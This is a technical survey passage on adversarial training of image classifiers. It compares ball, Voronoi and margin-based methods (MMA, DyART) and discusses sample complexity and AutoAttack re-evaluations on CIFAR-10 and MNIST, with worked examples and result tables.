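$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt{1-\epsilon}}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}}\right)^k=\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon}}\right)^k\ \ge\ 2^{k/2}$$

The exponent is the dimension of the surface, not the number of pixels.

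If samples lie on a line, spaced $s$ apart, balls of radius 1 centred on them cover the line when $s$ is at most 2. To also cover the points at height 0.9 above the line, the balls must reach those above the midpoints between samples, which are the hardest to cover. This requires $(s/2)^2+0.81\le1$, so $s$ can be at most 0.87.

On a square grid with spacing $s$ in $k$ dimensions, the centre of a cell is $\sqrt k\,s/2$ from its corners, so the condition becomes $ks^2/4\le0.19$. In 10 dimensions, $s$ can be at most 0.28. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, the right-hand side is 0.40, so $s$ can be up to 0.40 in 10 dimensions. The approximate counts below are for one sheet with sides of length 10.

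| Dimension of the sheet | Spacing, balls | Samples, balls | Spacing, nearest neighbour | Samples, nearest neighbour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 11 | 1.26 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 263 | 0.89 | 125 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 11 million | 0.57 | 1.7 million | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.40 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 41 |

In 10 dimensions, the nearest-neighbour classifier needs 41 times fewer samples, but it still needs about 95 trillion. If photographs vary in even 10 independent ways on this scale, coverage alone is not enough for either method.

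### Networks generalise past the balls

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state that their theorem applies only if the learner has no guarantee outside the balls. Their proof allows the learner to be wrong at every point it has not covered. Real networks do much better. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with PGD until it classified essentially the whole training set correctly under attack. It classified 47% of attacked test images correctly. That is a large drop from its training accuracy, but a network that behaved arbitrarily outside the training balls would have classified almost none of them correctly.

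A linear example shows how much the training procedure can add to the bare guarantee. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) considers two classes that a linear classifier can separate. Let $\gamma$ be the largest $\ell_2$ margin that any linear classifier achieves on the training set, and let the attack radius be $\alpha<\gamma$. Each round of training perturbs the training inputs against the current classifier and adds the results to a growing collection.

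Suppose the learner then picks any classifier that correctly labels every point collected so far. Charles and colleagues prove that, even with just two training points, an unlucky series of choices can keep the margin small for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the input dimension. Each perturbed point rules out only classifiers similar to the one it was made to fool, and a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many dissimilar ones.

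Gradient steps on the perturbed inputs avoid this. They reach a margin of $\alpha$ in a number of steps that is polynomial in $1/(\gamma-\alpha)$, whereas gradient descent on clean inputs can need exponentially many. The argument is short for the perceptron, a simple linear learner, when it adjusts its weights only at inputs whose margin is at most $\alpha$. If the inputs have length at most 1:

1. Each adjustment increases the weight vector's component along the best separating direction by at least $\gamma-\alpha$.
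2. Each adjustment adds at most $(1+\alpha)^2$ to the squared length of the weight vector.
3. A component cannot exceed the length of the whole vector, so after $T$ adjustments $T(\gamma-\alpha)\le\sqrt T(1+\alpha)$.

Hence $T\le\big((1+\alpha)/(\gamma-\alpha)\big)^2$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.25$, the learner stops after at most 25 adjustments. With $\alpha=0.4$, the limit is 196 because the required margin is closer to the best possible margin.

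Charles and colleagues checked the theory on synthetic points and on measurements of iris flowers. The margin rose quickly to $\alpha$ and then grew slowly, so training with a fixed radius did little to increase the margin beyond that radius. All these margins are for linear classifiers on their training inputs, so they are not evidence of robustness at new inputs. They do show that classifying every point seen so far correctly can guarantee very little, and that gradient training can achieve far more than that guarantee implies.

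### What the experiments on synthetic surfaces support

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the model on two flat square sheets, again two units apart, inside spaces of increasing dimension. They placed 450 training points on a grid with spacing $\sqrt2$ and tested at the centres of the grid cells. These centres are exactly 1 from the nearest training points, so any step off the sheet leaves every ball of radius 1 around a training point. They trained a small network against PGD with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1. Attacks succeeded within that radius and needed smaller changes as the codimension grew. The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors.

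With 6,498 training points, every test point was within 0.25 of a sample. Robustness improved, but only slightly in high codimension. Poor coverage cannot explain the small gain, because balls of radius 1 around these samples contain every point above the sheet up to a height of $\sqrt{1-0.25^2}\approx0.97$, whatever the codimension. A network that classified every point in those balls correctly would have withstood every attack below that height. The remaining errors below 0.97 must be inside the balls, where the attack or the optimisation failed to make the network correct.

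The nearest-neighbour classifier's perfect score also may not show how many samples the classifier needs. The description suggests that both sheets carry the same grid. If so, every sample has a counterpart directly opposite it, and the nearest-neighbour boundary lies exactly halfway between the sheets whatever the grid spacing.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that balls of radius $\epsilon$ around a fixed number of samples fill a share of the volume of a tube of radius $\epsilon$ that approaches zero as the codimension grows. For the 450 points in codimension 500, the share is below 1%. But nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube is near its outer edge, so the balls around the 6,498 points fill at most about 10% of the tube even though they leave no gap below height 0.97. The volume share therefore makes it look easier than it is for an attacker to find an uncovered point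 with a small change.

A separate experiment on two concentric circles tested whether attacks lead off the surface. For ordinarily trained networks in codimension 1, 88% of the perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% of random directions, which supports the tube picture. In codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but this doesn't support the picture because more than 99% of random directions there are that close to perpendicular.

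### Voronoi cells in place of balls

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, proposed to close the gaps by letting the attacker go further. They replace the ball around each training input $x$ with its Voronoi cell, the set of points at least as close to $x$ as to any other training input:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathrm{Vor}(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

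Together the cells fill the whole input space, and their interiors do not overlap. They are small where another class is near and large elsewhere, so nobody has to choose a radius. Large balls can require two different labels for the same input. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) gives an example in which the points $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$ belong to different classes. With radius 1, each point lies in the other's ball, so no classifier can be right throughout both balls.

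The algorithm relaxes the definition by ignoring other inputs of the same class. For each training input $x$ in a batch:

1. Find the 10 nearest training inputs in each other class, which makes 90 for a ten-class problem.
2. Start at $x$ and compute a gradient step that raises the loss.
3. Check whether the step would end closer to any of those 90 inputs than to $x$. If it would, stop at the current point. Otherwise take the step and compute the next one.
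4. After a fixed number of steps or an early stop, update the network to lower the loss at the final point.

Stopping is a shortcut that avoids projecting back onto the cell. In $\ell_2$ the cells are convex, and the attacker could do this projection by solving a quadratic program. In other norms the cells may not be convex, which makes projection harder.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell scored each network by its accuracy under attack, averaged over all radii from zero to the largest they tested.

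| Data | Voronoi training | Ball training |
|---|---|---|
| Two sheets, codimension 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Two sheets, codimension 500 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On MNIST the two networks were nearly equal up to an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3. At 0.4, the Voronoi-trained network kept 76.3% accuracy and the ball-trained network 2.6%. But Mądry and colleagues had trained the ball-trained network for a radius of only 0.3. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a new network on balls of radius 0.4 for 150 epochs, its average was 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the earlier ball-trained network. The larger training radius thus accounts for about two thirds of the Voronoi-trained network's advantage, although the new network was less accurate than the other two at radii up to 0.3.

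On CIFAR-10, Voronoi training did better at large radii but lost clean accuracy. All the tests used only FGSM and the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without a random start. The 76.3% figure in particular needs testing with a stronger attack.

There is also reason to doubt the objective itself, because complete success at Voronoi training would turn the network into a nearest-neighbour classifier. Kim and colleagues study an attacker restricted to both the Voronoi cell and a ball. They prove that when the ball grows without limit, the nearest-neighbour classifier is the most robust classifier on the training data, and is unique apart from ties on the cell boundaries. Restricting the attacker to the cell makes no difference at small radii, because a ball whose radius is less than half the smallest distance between training inputs already lies inside its cell.

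Pixel distance is a poor guide to the content of photographs. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, split CIFAR-10 into its 45 possible two-class problems, such as dogs against frogs. They compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. Their average test results, in percent, were:

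| Classifier | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75.1 | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2 | 58.5 | 14.1 |
| TRADES, best settings for each problem | 92.7 | 73.4 | 27.9 |
| TRADES, trained in both norms | 94.4 | 72.6 | 28.6 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier gets a quarter of clean images wrong, while guessing would get half wrong. This may be why Voronoi training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The advantage of Voronoi training is in $\ell_2$ robustness, where it beats every version of TRADES. Hagai and Weiss understate how much the $\ell_2$ perturbations differ from those in training when they call the difference slight. The $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.74 contains the entire $\ell_\infty$ set and also lets the attacker concentrate large changes on a few pixels. Even so, training TRADES in both norms barely helped.

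### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues asked whether some problems require more training data for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy, whichever algorithm is used. In their main model, the two classes have means $\theta$ and $-\theta$, and each of the $d$ features has Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt d$, and $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$. A single training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For an $\ell_\infty$ radius $\epsilon$ that is a small constant, learning a robust classifier requires on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, every algorithm has a robust error near one half.

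Suppose inputs have $d=10{,}000$ features, each with mean $\pm1$ depending on the class and standard deviation $\sigma=5$. A simple classifier's weights are the average of the training examples, with signs flipped for the negative class. With one example, a new input's score for its correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so clean errors are very rare. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute size of about 4. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can lower the score by $0.5\times10{,}000\times4\approx20{,}000$, which is enough to cause an error on almost every input. Averaging 16 examples reduces the noise, and the average absolute size of the weights falls to 1.3. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 6,500, so nearly all predictions stay correct.

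The gap depends on the data. In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either −1 or +1. An attacker who can change each feature by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so rounding the features back to their original values undoes the attack, and one example is enough again. Linear classifiers without the rounding step still need many more. MNIST images are almost black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Robustness on MNIST, including the gain from Voronoi training, is therefore weak evidence of robustness on photographs.

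Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of three image collections. The networks needed far more training images to reach a given accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

Later results on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. Hagai and Weiss report that adversarial training reaches a robust accuracy above 60% with the original images and above 70% with additional data. One leading method added 50 million images generated by a diffusion model to the 50,000 originals. The networks and training methods also changed, so the additional data may not account for the whole difference.

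Better coverage by balls probably explains little of the gain, because a thousand times as many samples only halves the grid spacing on a 10-dimensional surface and shrinks it by a factor of 1.4 on a 20-dimensional one. More likely, the extra images help the network generalise between samples. That benefit did not extend to the larger $\ell_2$ changes. Hagai and Weiss tested 69 published CIFAR-10 networks built for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, including some trained with millions of additional images, and the nearest-neighbour classifier had higher $\ell_2$ robust accuracy than almost all of them.

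## Enlarge each input's distance to the decision boundary

Ball training and Voronoi training both fix in advance the region around each input where the network must be correct. A margin objective instead pushes the nearest error as far from each input as possible, and this distance may differ from image to image. This seems sensible for photographs, since some are much closer to another class than others. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proposed one such method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, in *MMA Training*.

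### The MMA objective

Let $d_\theta(x,y)$ be the input margin. MMA minimises

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}J_\theta(x_j,y_j)$$

where $J$ is an ordinary classification loss and $\beta$ weights it. With a threshold $d_{\max}$ of 12/255, an image whose margin is 5/255 contributes 7/255, and an image whose margin is 12/255 or more contributes nothing. A misclassified image has no margin to enlarge, so the second sum first tries to get it right.

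The difficulty is the gradient of $d_\theta$. The margin is the solution of a search for the nearest error, and the set of errors changes with the parameters. Danskin's theorem, which justifies the update in ordinary adversarial training, therefore does not apply. There is still a simple answer. Let $\delta^*$ be the shortest perturbation that causes an error, let $\hat x=x+\delta^*$, and let $\phi$ be the logit margin, which is zero at $\hat x$. An update that raises $\phi$ at $\hat x$ makes that point correct, so the boundary retreats. The distance it retreats is the rise in $\phi$ divided by the slope of $\phi$ there:

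$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\hat x,\theta)}{\lVert\nabla_x\,\phi(\hat x,\theta)\rVert_q},\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

Here $\ell_p$ is the norm that measures the margin, so $q=1$ for $\ell_\infty$ and $q=2$ for $\ell_2$. In the linear classifier with $w=(2,-1)$, the input $(1,\,0.5)$ has a score of 1.5 and an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 0.5. Adding 0.3 to the score everywhere increases the margin by $0.3/3=0.1$, to $1.8/3=0.6$.

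*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula in this form for every $\ell_p$ norm. Ding and colleagues' earlier version requires a smooth norm and a smooth network, and has the same magnitude in $\ell_2$. Their printed formula lacks a minus sign, but their algorithm moves in the right direction. For networks with kinks, they prove only that some change to the parameters both lowers the loss at $\hat x$ and enlarges the margin. Both results assume that the nearest error is unique. If two errors are equally near, correcting one leaves the margin unchanged.

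### The soft logit margin and the search

Ding and colleagues found the gradients of the logit margin unstable, because the highest-scoring wrong class can change from one step to the next. They replaced the maximum over wrong classes with a smooth version, which gives the soft logit margin loss:

$$L^{\text{SLM}}_\theta(x,y)=\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{f_\theta(x)_j}-f_\theta(x)_y$$

This loss is zero exactly on the soft boundary, where the correct class has probability one half and cross-entropy equals $\log 2$. With more than two classes, the prediction can still be correct when that probability is below one half, so the distance to the soft boundary is a lower bound on the input margin, and enlarging it is a conservative way to enlarge the margin.

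The gradient of cross-entropy equals the gradient of the soft loss times the total probability of the wrong classes. That probability is always one half at the soft boundary, so MMA lowers cross-entropy at the nearest error it has found. But MMA omits the division by the slope, so images around which the logit margin falls steeply influence the update more than they would under the true margin gradient.

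Nobody can find the nearest error of a deep network exactly. For each correctly classified CIFAR-10 image, MMA approximates it as follows.

1. Take the distance found for this image in the previous epoch as the radius, and run 10 steps of PGD on the soft loss.
2. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation. If the image is still classified correctly there, search further out along this direction, up to $1.05\,d_{\max}$. Otherwise search between the original image and the PGD point.
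3. Halve the search interval ten times to locate the point where the soft loss crosses zero.
4. If the distance to that point is below $d_{\max}$, add the perturbed image to the batch. If it is larger, or the search finds no crossing, leave the image out.

For the linear input above, PGD with radius 0.2 stops at $(0.8,\,0.7)$, where the classifier is still correct. With $d_{\max}=1$, the search covers distances from 0.2 to 1.05. The classifier is wrong at the midpoint, 0.625, and correct at the next midpoint, 0.4125, and the interval shrinks towards 0.5.

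In a deep network, the halving search locates the boundary crossing precisely, but only along one direction. It can miss a nearer error in another direction and so overestimate the distance to the soft boundary. This matters more in MMA than in training with a fixed radius, where a weak attack still supplies a perturbed image. A failed search in MMA makes a fragile image look safe and removes it from the margin part of the loss.

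### Why MMA needs a clean loss

Networks trained only on this objective had a very flat loss around each image, which made it harder for PGD to find errors during training. Ding and colleagues therefore gave a weight of 1/3 to cross-entropy on all the clean images and 2/3 to the MMA loss. Lowering the loss at a clean image makes the loss rise more steeply between that image and the boundary.

They measured the effect by attacking each network with PGD and then adding transferred attacks, which are perturbations made against other networks. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 networks with $d_{\max}=32/255$ and two random seeds per version. Robust accuracy is for perturbations of up to 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$.

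| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD only | PGD and transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without clean loss, seed 0 | 86.11% | 53.70% | 46.31% |
| Without clean loss, seed 1 | 86.36% | 56.02% | 47.12% |
| With clean loss, seed 0 | 84.36% | 50.20% | 47.18% |
| With clean loss, seed 1 | 84.76% | 48.23% | 45.95% |

The clean loss cut the gap between the last two columns from about 8 points to between 2 and 3. It did not improve average robust accuracy at this radius, which was 46.7% without it and 46.6% with it. At 16/255, it raised the average from 16.0% to 18.6%. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.7 points, which is odd for a loss on clean images. Ding and colleagues explain that steeper surfaces make the training attack stronger, so training puts more emphasis on robustness.

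They also argue that the remaining gap is probably not caused by gradient masking, because a gradient-free attack found no errors that PGD had missed. That test used 100 images, so a gap of three points would be three images. When a transferred perturbation succeeds where PGD fails, that is itself evidence of gradient masking.

### A training radius below or above the margin

MMA's case against a fixed radius rests on a theorem about a single update. Let the loss be the logit margin with its sign reversed, so that a positive loss means an error. Suppose an update lowers the worst loss within radius $\epsilon$, which was $\rho$. Ding and colleagues prove that the shortest distance at which the loss reaches $\rho$ cannot shrink. The link to the margin depends on the radius:

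- If $\epsilon$ is smaller than the margin, $\rho$ is at most zero. The loss reaches $\rho$ no later than it reaches zero, so training raises a lower bound on the margin.
- If $\epsilon$ equals the margin, $\rho$ is zero and training raises the margin itself.
- If $\epsilon$ is larger than the margin, $\rho$ is at least zero, and training raises only an upper bound.

Suppose the training radius is 0.8 and the loss at distance $d$ from an input is $d-0.5$, so the margin is 0.5. Two possible updates lower the loss at distance 0.8 by the same amount.

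| Loss at distance $d$ | Loss at 0.8 | Margin | Distance where the loss reaches 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: $d-0.5$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| After: $d-0.6$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| After: $0.5(d-0.4)$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Nothing in training favours $d-0.6$ over the alternative, although the alternative brings the nearest error closer. The alternative even raises the upper bound by more.

Training with a radius of 0.3 would prevent the harmful update, because that update raises the loss at 0.3 from −0.2 to −0.05. But a radius smaller than the margin does not protect the whole margin. An update to $2d-0.85$ lowers the loss at 0.3 to −0.25 but shrinks the margin from 0.5 to 0.425. An update that lowers the loss at 0.3 can't shrink the margin below 0.3, so the classifier still withstands changes of up to 0.3, which is enough if it doesn't have to withstand larger ones.

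The theorem is also only a limited objection to adversarial training. If training continues until an image's worst loss at radius 0.8 is negative, its margin must exceed 0.8, regardless of how the margin changed earlier in training. But if the loss never becomes negative at the chosen radius, the margin can stay small or shrink.

Ding and colleagues tracked the $\ell_2$ margins of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images. At the end of training, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05 under PGD training with radius 2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA with threshold 3. They conclude that PGD training fails to enlarge the margins of hard images.

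However, a radius of 2.5 is five times the usual $\ell_2$ radius, and a misclassified image counts as having a margin of zero. Without any attack, the PGD network misclassified 34.8% of test images and the MMA network 17.9%. These errors could explain nearly all of the difference in small margins between the two networks.

It is fairer to compare networks with similar clean accuracy. On 1,000 test images, PGD training with radius 1 gave 83.8% clean accuracy and MMA with threshold 2 gave 84.2%. The average distance to an error was 1.01 with PGD and 1.03 with MMA. For a quarter of the images, the distance was below 0.30 with PGD and below 0.26 with MMA. PGD with a well-chosen fixed radius therefore did no worse than MMA on the images closest to an error.

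### Growing the radius during training

At the start of training, nearly all margins are small, so a large fixed radius exceeds them. The theorem suggests starting with a small radius and increasing it. Ding and colleagues tested this by raising the radius linearly from zero to its final value over the first 50 epochs. In their CIFAR-10 results below, PGD-24 means PGD training with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 24/255, and MMA-32 means MMA training with a threshold of 32/255. They downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it themselves.

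| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| PGD-24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| PGD-24, growing radius | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

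PGD-24, which trains on PGD attacks at a fixed radius of 24/255, did no better than always guessing the same class. Increasing the radius during training made training work at 24/255, and also at 28/255 and 32/255. For models trained at 8/255 and 16/255, where a fixed radius already worked, increasing the radius during training changed robust accuracy against 8/255 attacks by less than one percentage point.

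The rescue is consistent with the theorem, but it could have another explanation. A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of 2.30 under any attack. If a large radius pushes the loss above 2.30 early in training, the network can easily lower it by producing the same output for every image. Increasing the radius gradually would avoid this problem too.

On MNIST, PGD training worked about as well as MMA when its radius grew during training. With a fixed $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.45, PGD training failed completely. With a growing radius, it reached 98.89% clean accuracy and 87.28% robust accuracy at radius 0.4, while the better of two MMA runs reached 98.95% and 85.24%. Ding and colleagues suggest that the task is so easy that images do not need individual radii.

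### What AutoAttack found in the MMA network

At 8/255, MMA-32 leads PGD-8 by 0.71 points in the table above, which is less than the 1.23-point difference between MMA-32's two seeds. The stronger evidence for MMA is its lead of more than six points at 16/255 and its tolerance of a badly chosen setting. Raising the MMA threshold from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by about four points, while raising the PGD radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by sixteen.

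These results come from 320 PGD attacks per image and radius, including transferred ones. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the released network, whose clean accuracy identifies it as MMA-32, and on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The results at 8/255 were:

| Attack | MMA-32 | PGD network |
|---|---|---|
| The 320 combined PGD attacks | 47.18% | 44.68% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 50.12% | 44.75% |
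| APGD on a rescaled logit margin, no target | 50.26% | 46.03% |
| APGD on a rescaled logit margin, nine target classes | 41.74% | 44.28% |
| All of AutoAttack | 41.44% | 44.04% |

MMA led the TRADES network by 2.5 points in the MMA comparison but trailed it by 2.6 points under AutoAttack. The TRADES network's score barely changed, from 52.92% in the MMA comparison to 53.08% under AutoAttack at the almost identical radius of 0.031.

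The results suggest that the MMA figure was too high because, for many images, untargeted attacks did not pursue a wrong class that would have fooled the network. PGD without transferred attacks left the MMA network with 50.20% accuracy, and both untargeted versions of APGD gave about the same, so neither better step sizes nor replacing cross-entropy with a rescaled logit margin made the attack stronger. Attacking each wrong class in turn lowered accuracy by more than eight points, compared with less than two for the PGD-trained network.

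During training, MMA searches for errors with untargeted PGD, then searches along the direction PGD found. This search probably missed the same errors, so training enlarged the distance to the errors it found and left nearer ones in place. This is an inference, since Croce and Hein do not investigate the cause. The explanation fits their result for a released $\ell_2$ network with a much smaller threshold, where AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 66.18% by only 0.09 points. Transferred attacks had also barely changed that network's accuracy.

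Xu and colleagues retrained MMA on a larger network and measured 44.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 53.20% for ordinary adversarial training on the same network. MMA also scored lower at 16/255 (13.78% against 16.12%), although it had appeared better at large radii in weaker tests.

### Estimating the margin from one gradient

A cheaper approach avoids the search altogether. Elsayed and colleagues proposed in 2018 to estimate the distance from the network's scores and gradients at the original image. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, give the estimate for a wrong class $j$ as

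$$\tilde d_j(x,y)=\frac{f_\theta(x)_y-f_\theta(x)_j}{\lVert\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_y-\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_j\rVert_q}$$

The loss for each wrong class $j$ is $\max\{0,\gamma-\tilde d_j\}$, where $\gamma$ is the desired margin and $\tilde d_j$ is the estimated distance from the image to the decision boundary between class $j$ and the correct class. Training uses the sum or the maximum of these losses over the wrong classes. The estimate is negative when the image is misclassified as class $j$, so the same formula works for correctly classified and misclassified images. Elsayed and colleagues also applied this loss to distances in the network's hidden layers.

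The estimate is exact for a linear classifier, and in the running example it is $1.5/3=0.5$. A deep network's scores can curve between the image and the boundary, which can make the estimate too small or too large. If the logit margin at distance $t$ along the attack direction is $1-6t+6t^2$, the estimate is $1/6\approx0.17$, while the first error is at 0.21. If the margin is $1-0.5t-10t^2$, the estimate is 2, but the first error is at 0.29, so an image with a large estimated distance can still be misclassified after a small perturbation.

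Differentiating the denominator of the margin estimate requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so Elsayed and colleagues treated it as a constant when computing the training gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the true estimate unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator both grow tenfold. With the denominator held constant, the same change appears to increase the margin tenfold. Training can therefore increase the logits without moving the decision boundary, and larger logits can mask gradients.

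Brooks and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older and fairly small image network, with this loss on CIFAR-10. They then added parts of DyART, the more elaborate margin method of Xu and colleagues. These included a burn-in of ordinary training for some epochs and FAB, an attack that looks for the nearest error by repeatedly projecting onto a linear approximation of the boundary. These are their results at 8/255 for the networks with the highest accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy. The weight multiplies the margin loss.

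| Training | Clean | APGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| First-order margin loss, weight 25 | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| First-order estimate replaced by FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
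| FAB and a soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The last column contradicts Brooks and colleagues' conclusion that burn-in and an exponential cost greatly improve robustness. AutoAttack found an error for nearly every image unless the network was trained with full DyART. A fall from 49.26% to 0.13% is a clear case of gradient masking, and growing logits are a plausible cause. Dividing the logits by a constant before running APGD would test that explanation.

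### Which margins to enlarge

Margin losses also differ in how much weight they give to small margins relative to large ones. A support vector machine, a classical linear classifier, maximises the smallest margin in the training set. MMA in effect maximises the average margin of the correctly classified images, counting each margin only up to the threshold.

Wu and Yu argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that ordinary training increases the smallest margin but reduces the average margin. When they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the smallest margin rose towards that of the support vector machine, as theory predicts for separable data, while the average margin fell for most of training. They saw the same pattern in small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

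Their remedy rewards a large average margin in the network's last hidden layer, up to a cap, and limits how much each layer can stretch distances. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it raised the average estimated $\ell_2$ margin from 0.09 to 0.31, and accuracy under PGD at radius 0.2 from 39.81% to 59.84%. The PGD figures look unreliable because the attack probably stalled on some images. The ordinarily trained network still scored 36.27% at radius 0.4, almost as high as at 0.3, whereas Ding and colleagues' ordinarily trained network scored 0.01% at 0.5.

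The average margin is a poor substitute for robust accuracy at a given radius. Suppose three images have margins of 2/255, 7/255 and 9/255, and the classifier must withstand perturbations of up to 8/255. Raising the largest margin to 21/255 increases the average from 6/255 to 10/255 but still leaves only that image robust. Raising the middle margin to 9/255 instead increases the average only to about 6.7/255 but makes a second image robust.

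The $\ell_2$ networks of Ding and colleagues show the same conflict. PGD training with radius 2.5 gave a larger average distance than training with radius 1 (1.19 versus 1.01), but lower accuracy at radius 0.5 (55.60% versus 66.69%). A threshold such as $d_{\max}$ limits this effect by ignoring margins that are already large, so it should not be far above the attack radius of interest.

### DyART and the speed of the boundary

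Xu and colleagues asked what one training update does to the margin of each image. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an input as the rate at which its margin grows. If the parameters change at the rate $\theta'(t)$, the gradient formula for the margin gives

$$s(x,t)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\hat x,\theta)\cdot\theta'(t)}{\lVert\nabla_x\,\phi(\hat x,\theta)\rVert_q}$$

A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image. In the linear example, if the score rises everywhere at a rate of 0.3, the $\ell_\infty$ margin grows at a rate of 0.1. The formula also holds at an error that is only locally the nearest to the image, where it gives the speed of that part of the boundary.

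They measured these speeds for one update of PGD training at radius 8/255 on two CIFAR-10 networks, one ordinarily trained and one partly robust. Among the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, which most needed larger margins, 28.8% and 29.4% for the two networks had negative speeds, meaning the update moved the boundary closer to them.

The training radius is larger than the margin for these images, so the theorem of Ding and colleagues allows this outcome. It could also occur because all the images share the same parameters, so an update that helps most images in a batch can hurt the rest. The measurement does not distinguish between these two causes.

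DyART, short for Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, aims to reduce the number of shrinking margins. It assigns each margin $R$ a cost

$$h(R)=\begin{cases}\tfrac1\alpha e^{-\alpha R}, & R<r_0\\ 0, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The loss decreases as the margin grows, and it decreases fastest when the margin is small. DyART measures $R$ to a soft boundary like MMA's, but with an adjustable sharpness $\beta$. The two soft boundaries coincide at $\beta=1$. DyART uses $\beta=5$, which limits the logit margin on its soft boundary to at most $(\log 9)/5\approx0.44$ for ten classes, so its boundary is closer than MMA's to the true decision boundary.

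Training on CIFAR-10 then works as follows.

1. Train on clean images for 10 epochs, because the margin cost applies only to images inside their soft boundary.
2. For each such image in a batch, run 20 steps of an adapted FAB attack to find the nearest point on the soft boundary.
3. Compute the gradient of the cost from the margin formula, including the division by the slope that MMA leaves out.
4. Multiply this gradient by $\lambda=1000$, add the gradient of the clean cross-entropy and update the network. Gradient clipping limits the size of the update.

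With the soft boundary, each FAB step takes about as much compute as a PGD step, regardless of the number of classes. Twenty FAB steps therefore take roughly twice as much compute as the usual ten PGD steps.

Xu and colleagues compared DyART with other methods on a large CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack, with settings chosen for the best result at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
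|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

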